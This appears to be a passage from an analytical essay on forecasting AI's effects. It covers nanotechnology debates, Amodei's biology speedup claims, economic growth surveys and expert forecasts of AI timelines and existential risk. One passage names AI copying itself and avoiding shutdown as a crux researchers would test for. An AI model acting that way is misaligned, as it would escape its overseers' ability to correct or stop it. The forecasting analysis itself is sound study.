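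Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and need no separate control. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that make proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley asked whether the machines would contain enzymes. If so, he argued, they would need water, and they couldn't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials in modern technology. If not, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

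Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together instead of letting them drift in a liquid, and holding the molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that, for suitable molecules, each step could run about a million times a second and be as reliable as a switch in a computer. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom the right one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably had to be "very, very short".

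The length of Smalley's list matters much more than the argument about fingers, which was mostly a distraction because Drexler's designs had none. Living cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, but not that dry ones could build almost anything. Drexler's calculation covers only reactions that someone has already found suitable. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports another objection from the chemist Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines. He said that designs based on cars or factories make no sense at this scale, where heat constantly shakes every part.

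A National Research Council committee reviewed Drexler's ideas on behalf of the US government in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It found that his arguments used accepted science but were hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. It noted that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that the factories he proposed would reach, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler calls these recommendations favorable in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, but they support the research without endorsing his expectations about the results.

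Error rates show why such details matter. If a product has a million parts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going in wrong, the chance of a perfect product is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the error rate is ten times as high, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Drexler's designs include spare parts so that a few errors do no harm, but the factory still works only if errors are rare enough.

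Some of the missing demonstrations were published this year. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using a microscope that can manipulate single molecules to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface, then adding more to build short chains. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, described adding carbon atoms to silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. So mechanical positioning can produce intended reactions without enzymes, which is evidence against Smalley's broadest claim. But these are only a few entries on his list, and far from a factory that can copy itself.

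### Why "no law forbids it" is not a forecast

A proof that something is possible does raise its probability, but only by ruling out the chance that it is impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that desktop molecular factories are physically possible, and a 3% chance that someone will build one by 2036. If a perfect argument then settles that they are possible, the 3% becomes

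0.03 / 0.6 = 5%

A forecaster who was already sure that the factories were possible would learn nothing and stay at the original number.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts most of Drexler's engineering. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that it is consistent with today's rate of progress continuing for centuries, and also with a tenfold slowdown that would make the work take millennia. Hanson guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. AI might shorten this a great deal, but the argument for that would have to rest on evidence about AI and laboratories, since the physics is the same either way.

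According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within 30 years. The missed 2016 deadline is evidence against his timing but hardly any against his physics. In his piece for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that revolutionary results "will not come quickly".

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also used the title *Machines of Loving Grace* for a 2024 essay about what AI could achieve if everything goes well. Unlike Drexler, he estimates how fast progress would be. He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives as they would have in 50 to 100 years of work by people alone.

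He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct experiments through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about AI's risks.

Amodei thinks other constraints would keep so much intelligence from transforming the world overnight. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is holding a task back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and institutions also slow things down, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, such as by developing laboratory tests to replace animal experiments.

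His argument for a tenfold speedup in biology has several steps:

- About one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in the field.
- A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took about 25 years to realize how they could use it.
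- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

He is open to an even larger speedup, perhaps 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. But he is very skeptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others, and each takes time.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that ideas were the bottleneck in one case. But Amodei picked famous successes, and a fair test would also count discoveries that scientists thought of early but needed decades of experiments to make. Repeated success may also come from having a large laboratory and reliable funding. And he attributes some delays to other scientists failing to support promising work, a problem that more intelligence might not solve.

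His list of results is bolder than his trends justify. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut the rate by 87%, and reaching 95% would take 148 years. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. Adding another 35 years would give only 110. Getting near 150 requires assuming that life expectancy will rise by the same factor again. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and that slowing aging would take different methods.

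*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Amodei is too cautious because he seems to assume that AI will remain only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it could keep improving. Amodei responds in a footnote to his essay that AI will probably help to create better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

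### Drug trials as a bottleneck

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, of which four go to discovery and six to trials in patients. If AI makes discovery instant and trials take as long as before, the speedup is

10 / 6 ≈ 1.67

More generally, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. With *f* at 0.4, no value of *s* can take the total past 1.67. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks in AI research uses the same arithmetic.

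But this is the speedup for a single drug, and Amodei's claim is about total progress. AI could design many more drugs at once, and companies could test them in parallel. Suppose AI discovers each drug instantly and finds ten times as many per year. Medicine would advance at its normal pace until the first of these drugs finished their trials, and ten times as fast afterwards.

| Length of trials | Normal years of progress in the first 5 years | In the first 10 years |
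|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5 | 46 |
| 3 years | 23 | 73 |
| 1 year | 41 | 91 |

With six-year trials, patients would notice nothing unusual for the first five years, but the ten-year total would come close to the bottom of Amodei's range. With one-year trials, his numbers look reasonable. He expects trials to take about a year, because they are slow mainly when a drug barely works and researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Researchers can test a vaccine quickly during a pandemic, though, because many people catch the disease within weeks. Even a very effective drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease might take years to show any effect.

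The table also assumes that hospitals would have enough patients, doctors and money to run ten times as many trials, and that each drug can be developed independently. If researchers must see how one drug performs before designing the next, ten years would allow only one complete round of six-year trials.

Scientists already report signs of this bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. These are self-reports, and the scientists were not using the kind of AI that Amodei describes, which would also run the experiments. Still,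 the responses suggest that AI is making ideas easier to produce sooner than it is making them easier to test.

### Kurzweil's date for escaping old age

Ray Kurzweil makes a more extreme claim about health. At a festival in 2024, he said that diligent people would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029, meaning that medical progress would add at least one year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. When someone then asked whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years, he answered "Absolutely", according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (the book chapter, not Amodei's essay).

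Over the 20th century, life expectancy at birth rose by about 0.35 years per year. Longevity escape velocity requires adult life expectancy to rise nearly three times that fast, and adults gained less than newborns did over that period.

Kurzweil's main evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He lists milestones in evolution and technology, from the first cells to the computer, and finds that the gaps between them get shorter. The book chapter's objection is that people remember more about recent times, so almost any list of milestones will be crowded near the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, the railroad and the germ theory of disease, among others. Critics also point out that exponential trends eventually level off. Kurzweil agrees, but he expects a new technology to take over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. That has happened in computing,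 but nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive on schedule.

Even if Kurzweil is right about computing, his law doesn't measure aging. A forecast of escape velocity would need data on how fast the death rates of older people are falling, and a reason to expect a sudden change. Trials make the date even harder to believe. If AI discovered a perfect treatment for aging today, six years of trials would end in December 2032. Researchers would also need a way to tell that a treatment adds decades of life without waiting decades. Amodei lists reliable biological measures of aging as perhaps the most important thing still missing. Kurzweil has already missed the date of a similar prediction. In 2009 he said that technology would return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

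### What economists expect from very capable AI

Abundance involves more than medicine, and between October 2025 and February 2026 Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the whole US economy. The researchers described three levels of AI that might exist by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

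On average, economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined, yet their median growth forecast was close to recent growth. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth, averaged over the five years before the date shown.

| Group | 2050, all scenarios | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid | Range for 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
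| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The range runs from the median of respondents' 10th percentile estimates to the median of their 90th percentile estimates, so many respondents were very unsure how such capable AI would affect growth.

Economists also expected fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one fell from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the long-run fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The fall could be good or bad news, because people also stop working when they can afford to.

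The economists cited familiar bottlenecks in their written explanations. Factories took decades to become more productive after electricity arrived, power plants and data centers take years to build, and the population is aging. No developed economy has sustained growth above 10% a year. Some respondents added that war or a social collapse caused by AI could reduce growth.

People who disagree about AI's economic effects may disagree about how capable it will become or about what capable AI would do. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what capable AI would do accounts for more of the disagreement about the long run. For example, suppose two forecasters both expect 2.5% growth without rapid AI progress. If both expect 4% growth with it, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.65% and 2.95%. If both instead give it a 20% chance, but one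 expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 4%. Better evidence that AI is improving quickly would do little to narrow the gap in the second case.

Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The rapid scenario required only that AI match the cost of human work, so growth could be higher if AI became far cheaper than people. The survey closed before METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That finding is a reason to raise the chance of the rapid scenario but not, by itself, the growth forecast for it.

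### The case for much faster growth

Some economists think these forecasts are far too low. In an ordinary economy, buying more machines without hiring more workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, a company can expand both by investing. In the simplest model of this,

growth rate = *i* × *y* − *d*

where *i* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *y* is how much a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. With *i* at 30% and *d* at 10%, the economy grows by 20% a year if *y* is $1, and by 5% if it is $0.50. If AI also does research that makes machines more productive, *y* rises and growth keeps accelerating.

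Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Trammell and Korinek, which describes models where automating both production and research leads to explosive growth. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2024 put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly even if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

The standard reply is another bottleneck argument. Suppose people want all goods and services in fixed proportions, and AI makes most work free but can't do the rest of it. Once every worker has moved to the remaining tasks, output can't rise any further.

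| Share of work that AI can't do | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if this takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times | 4.9% |
| 10% | 10 times | 9.6% |
| 1% | 100 times | 20.2% |

People would probably buy more of whatever became cheap, which would loosen these limits. But two economists who accept the same model can still disagree enormously if only one of them expects care, teaching and government to stay with people. Daron Acemoglu, the best-known skeptic, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because he thinks most of the tasks it can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably.

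Output per hour is a better sign than total output of whether AI helps people produce more, because investment in building AI adds to total output even if the finished data centers turn out to be useless. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. So explosive growth hasn't begun, but that is weak evidence about an economy with much more capable AI.

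### Who would get it

Some things would stay scarce even with unlimited factories. Suppose 1,000 families want one of 100 houses on a lake. If every family becomes ten times as rich, the price of the houses can rise tenfold, leaving the same 100 families in them. Better transport and taller buildings can make more land useful, but the supply of high status is fixed, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth.

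Drexler expects that with enough material wealth, most people would care little about differences in income. Hanson calls this wishful thinking, and says most economists have given up the idea that people will ever feel they have enough. The record since 1930 supports Hanson. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that year that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week, but people in rich countries chose to spend much of their new wealth on more goods. Health may be different, since one person's cure doesn't make another person sicker. If lake houses stayed scarce but disease almost disappeared, money would still have meaning, contrary to Musk's prediction, but most people would probably still call that world abundant.

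Ownership matters even for things that cost almost nothing to make. A film costs next to nothing to copy, but people pay for it because the law lets its owner charge. An AI-designed drug could likewise cost a few cents to make and still be expensive while its patent lasts. Most people get their share of the economy's output by working. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, unless governments tax it or people own shares. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Karger and colleagues, the median forecast in the rapid scenario was that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

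Employees' pay and benefits already make up an unusually small share of US income. The share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). AI is not the only possible cause, and pay can rise even if its share of income falls slightly.

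The strongest reason for optimism is that if output grows enough, even a small share of it is a lot. Suppose the poorer half of a population sees its share of income fall to a fifth of what it was. If total output rises tenfold, their income still doubles. But if output grows by 3.5% a year for 25 years, it reaches only 2.4 times its starting level, and they lose about half their income. So anyone who expects moderate growth has more reason to worry about distribution than someone who expects explosive growth.

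Governments could also share the gains directly. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. More of the public supported the last two, with 48% for a basic income and 57% for a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if plenty of work remains. If AI could do nearly all of it, people without savings would need some way other than work to get a share of output.

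Amodei is less confident that the gains from AI will be shared than that it will produce cures. He expects new treatments to spread widely in rich countries, because markets tend to lower prices and voters will demand access. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. The precedents are mixed. Mobile phones spread quickly through Africa without charity, and health campaigns wiped out smallpox, but people still die of diseases that cheap medicines can prevent. Amodei also sees no strong reason to think AI will help democracy, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance, and citizens who lose political power may find it harder to demand a share of the gains.

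His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from about $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years, well short of China's level, and about $12,400 after ten, which is close to it. Population growth would lower both figures.

Bringing the Prosperity Gap down to 1.5 by 2036 would take growth of 11.6% a year if everyone's income grew at the same rate. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10% in the late 20th century, but the world as a whole has never grown nearly that fast.

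## Asking experts and skilled forecasters

The growth forecasts for a world with very capable AI came from a survey, and many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe also come from surveys. Forecasters often turn to surveys when no trend or model covers a question. The value of the results depends on how researchers ask the questions and combine the answers, and on whether the respondents have any skill at forecasting decades ahead.

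*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. To forecast a milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

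An average like this can hide how much researchers disagree. It would show 10% by 2027 if every researcher gave a 10% chance, but also if one in ten was certain and the rest thought it impossible. In a later survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for roughly half of the variation.

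The choice of average also matters. Suppose five people put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1%, the geometric mean is 1.6% and the ordinary mean is 9.3%. The median ignores how far the highest estimate is from the others, which is sensible if that estimate comes from a misreading. But if each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better summary, even though it depends almost entirely on one person's estimate.

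### Different wording, different dates

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Both questions were about what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone would use them. For both, respondents were told to ignore cases where simply being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

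Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. One possibility is that respondents to the occupations question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job may have brought obstacles to mind, as support theory would predict. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

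Even for the same milestone, the dates depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years when machines would outperform people at every task. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

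Forecasts of catastrophe also depended on the question asked. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, including its claim that technological progress could become over ten times as fast within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance to a dramatic speedup within two years of machines outperforming people at everything. The shorter period may explain part of the difference.

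Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of these problems. Between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI researchers came to expect faster progress than evidence for any particular date.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

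Survey respondents usually earn the same whether they spend ten seconds or a week on a question. A prize for the best Brier score rewards the extra work on short-range questions, but for a forecast about 2100 the prize would come too late. Honest forecasts of extinction are even harder to reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares asking about extinction to asking employees whether their firm will go bankrupt when only a surviving firm can pay them, which makes 0% their most profitable answer whatever they believe.

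In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a reward that organizers can pay immediately. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into separate teams. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median, which they can't see. If they expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

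However, people could match one another without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. Each would say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modeling. They would win the prize with any of these answers if all three chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and that it leads everyone to the same number, they can only win by answering 500 million.

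The incentive can still distort honest beliefs. In their mathematical model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about matching the others, with weight *π*. The best forecast works out as

forecast = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

Suppose Anna's own estimate is 500 million deaths, she expects the others to average 100 million, and *π* is three times *α*. She will then report 200 million. If she expects the others to agree with her, she has no reason to depart from her own estimate. The model guarantees that she expects this by assuming that everyone receives unbiased information.

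In practice, a forecaster who has read an obscure study may do better by ignoring it, since the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

They also suggest keeping team membership secret, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate.

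A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions with answers due within four weeks, on topics such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. One group was promised prizes for the best Brier scores, and the reciprocal group was promised prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group was told that a lottery would decide the winners. Among the 1,284 participants, the Brier and reciprocal groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

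Lehmann points out that these participants were trying to match superforecasters, whose answers they may have seen as a close substitute for the truth. People might behave differently if they had to match others like themselves. In another study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of skilled forecasters tried to match each other when estimating how various policies would affect COVID deaths. Their medians were similar, but this doesn't show that they were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this general kind, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet.

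### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit threats to humanity's survival poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range substitutes are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was designed for such threats, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields from June to October 2022. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

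The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organizers combined these teams into mixed ones. In the last stage, participants saw another team's forecasts and arguments. They could revise their own forecasts throughout.

Months of discussion did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, even though they had an incentive to persuade each other. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

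A good record on ordinary questions can't easily show which of these low probabilities is better. Humanity has only one case to observe, but suppose forecasters could observe 100 independent cases like it. If the true probability of extinction were 3%, there would be a 5% chance that none of them ended in extinction. If the probability were 0.38%, the chance would be 68%. So even 100 cases without an extinction would favor the superforecasters' estimate by only about 14 to 1.

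The tournament also included short-range questions, partly to find out whether accuracy on them could help to settle the long-range dispute. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

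| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise, faster progress in language models, could explain all four of these results. They are therefore much weaker evidence for the experts than four independent results, which would favor them by about 65 to 1. The experts did worse than the skilled forecasters on some other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, but the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about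 equally accurate.

Experts and skilled forecasters both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but even the median didn't beat the algorithm that continued the trend.

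The olympiad question also illustrates a weakness of reciprocal scoring, which can encourage research but gives forecasters no reason to challenge a mistake the whole group shares. A superforecaster who privately gave AI a 30% chance of gold would have earned a Brier score of 0.49 by saying so, much better than the 0.95 for saying 2.3%. But if the reward had depended on matching other superforecasters, reporting the more accurate forecast would have cost them money.

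The participants who were most accurate on short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-range risk than the least accurate ones. With only 38 questions, the accuracy scores are a noisy measure of skill, so a real connection could be hard to detect. For now, the results give little reason to trust either group's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

### A debate between 20% and 0.12%

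The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project, held in April and May 2023, examined whether people would agree if they had more time to explore their differences. It included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The worried group consisted of experts, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

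Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

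The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are. They found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community. The lack of agreement is still informative, because haste or misunderstanding probably didn't cause it. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

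Both sides looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their beliefs about the risk. A person's current probability has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The institute gives the example of a worried participant at 25% who thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

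The event would greatly reassure this person, but they don't expect it to happen. If it doesn't, their estimate would rise by less than five points.

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes.

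Both sides thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics.

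The medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. Some skeptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points, which is another form of the reference class problem. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to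 see dangerous behavior in real systems.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found few differences among these professions, although people often expect economists to be more skeptical and company employees more optimistic.

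Wording can easily change what a survey result means. An early LEAP question asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. The panel's report instead said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out the discrepancy, following up on another reader's criticism.

The difference can be large. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it anyway. Their average forecast of the panel's vote is

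0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Someone certain that progress won't be rapid could also answer 26%, if they expected that many panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Some respondents probably didn't notice the distinction and gave their own probability of rapid progress. The institute has corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but readers still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind.

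The institute defended asking respondents to forecast the panel's vote because it can count the votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. titotal suggested asking for both the respondent's own probability and a forecast of the vote. The institute could then score the forecast and still report the respondent's own opinion, which is what most readers want to know.

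The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 on whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

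These dates leave out the futures in which the panel never agrees. Including them, the experts' chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but it shows why nobody should read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The average probabilities for the top levels were:

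| Level of impact | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

LEAP's first report also gave the Industrial Revolution as an example of Level 9. So experts in effect gave transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2040, though their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may expect AI to transform society before it can do nearly all desk work, or the two questions may have led them to think differently. Among people who answered the impact question in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

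These forecasts are far slower than those of the AI Futures Project, whose members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The survey closed about six months before METR published its finding about Anthropic's progress, so some panelists may have changed their minds since.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The difference can't all be attributed to speed, because weak government regulation, for example, could both speed up AI progress and make a catastrophe more likely.

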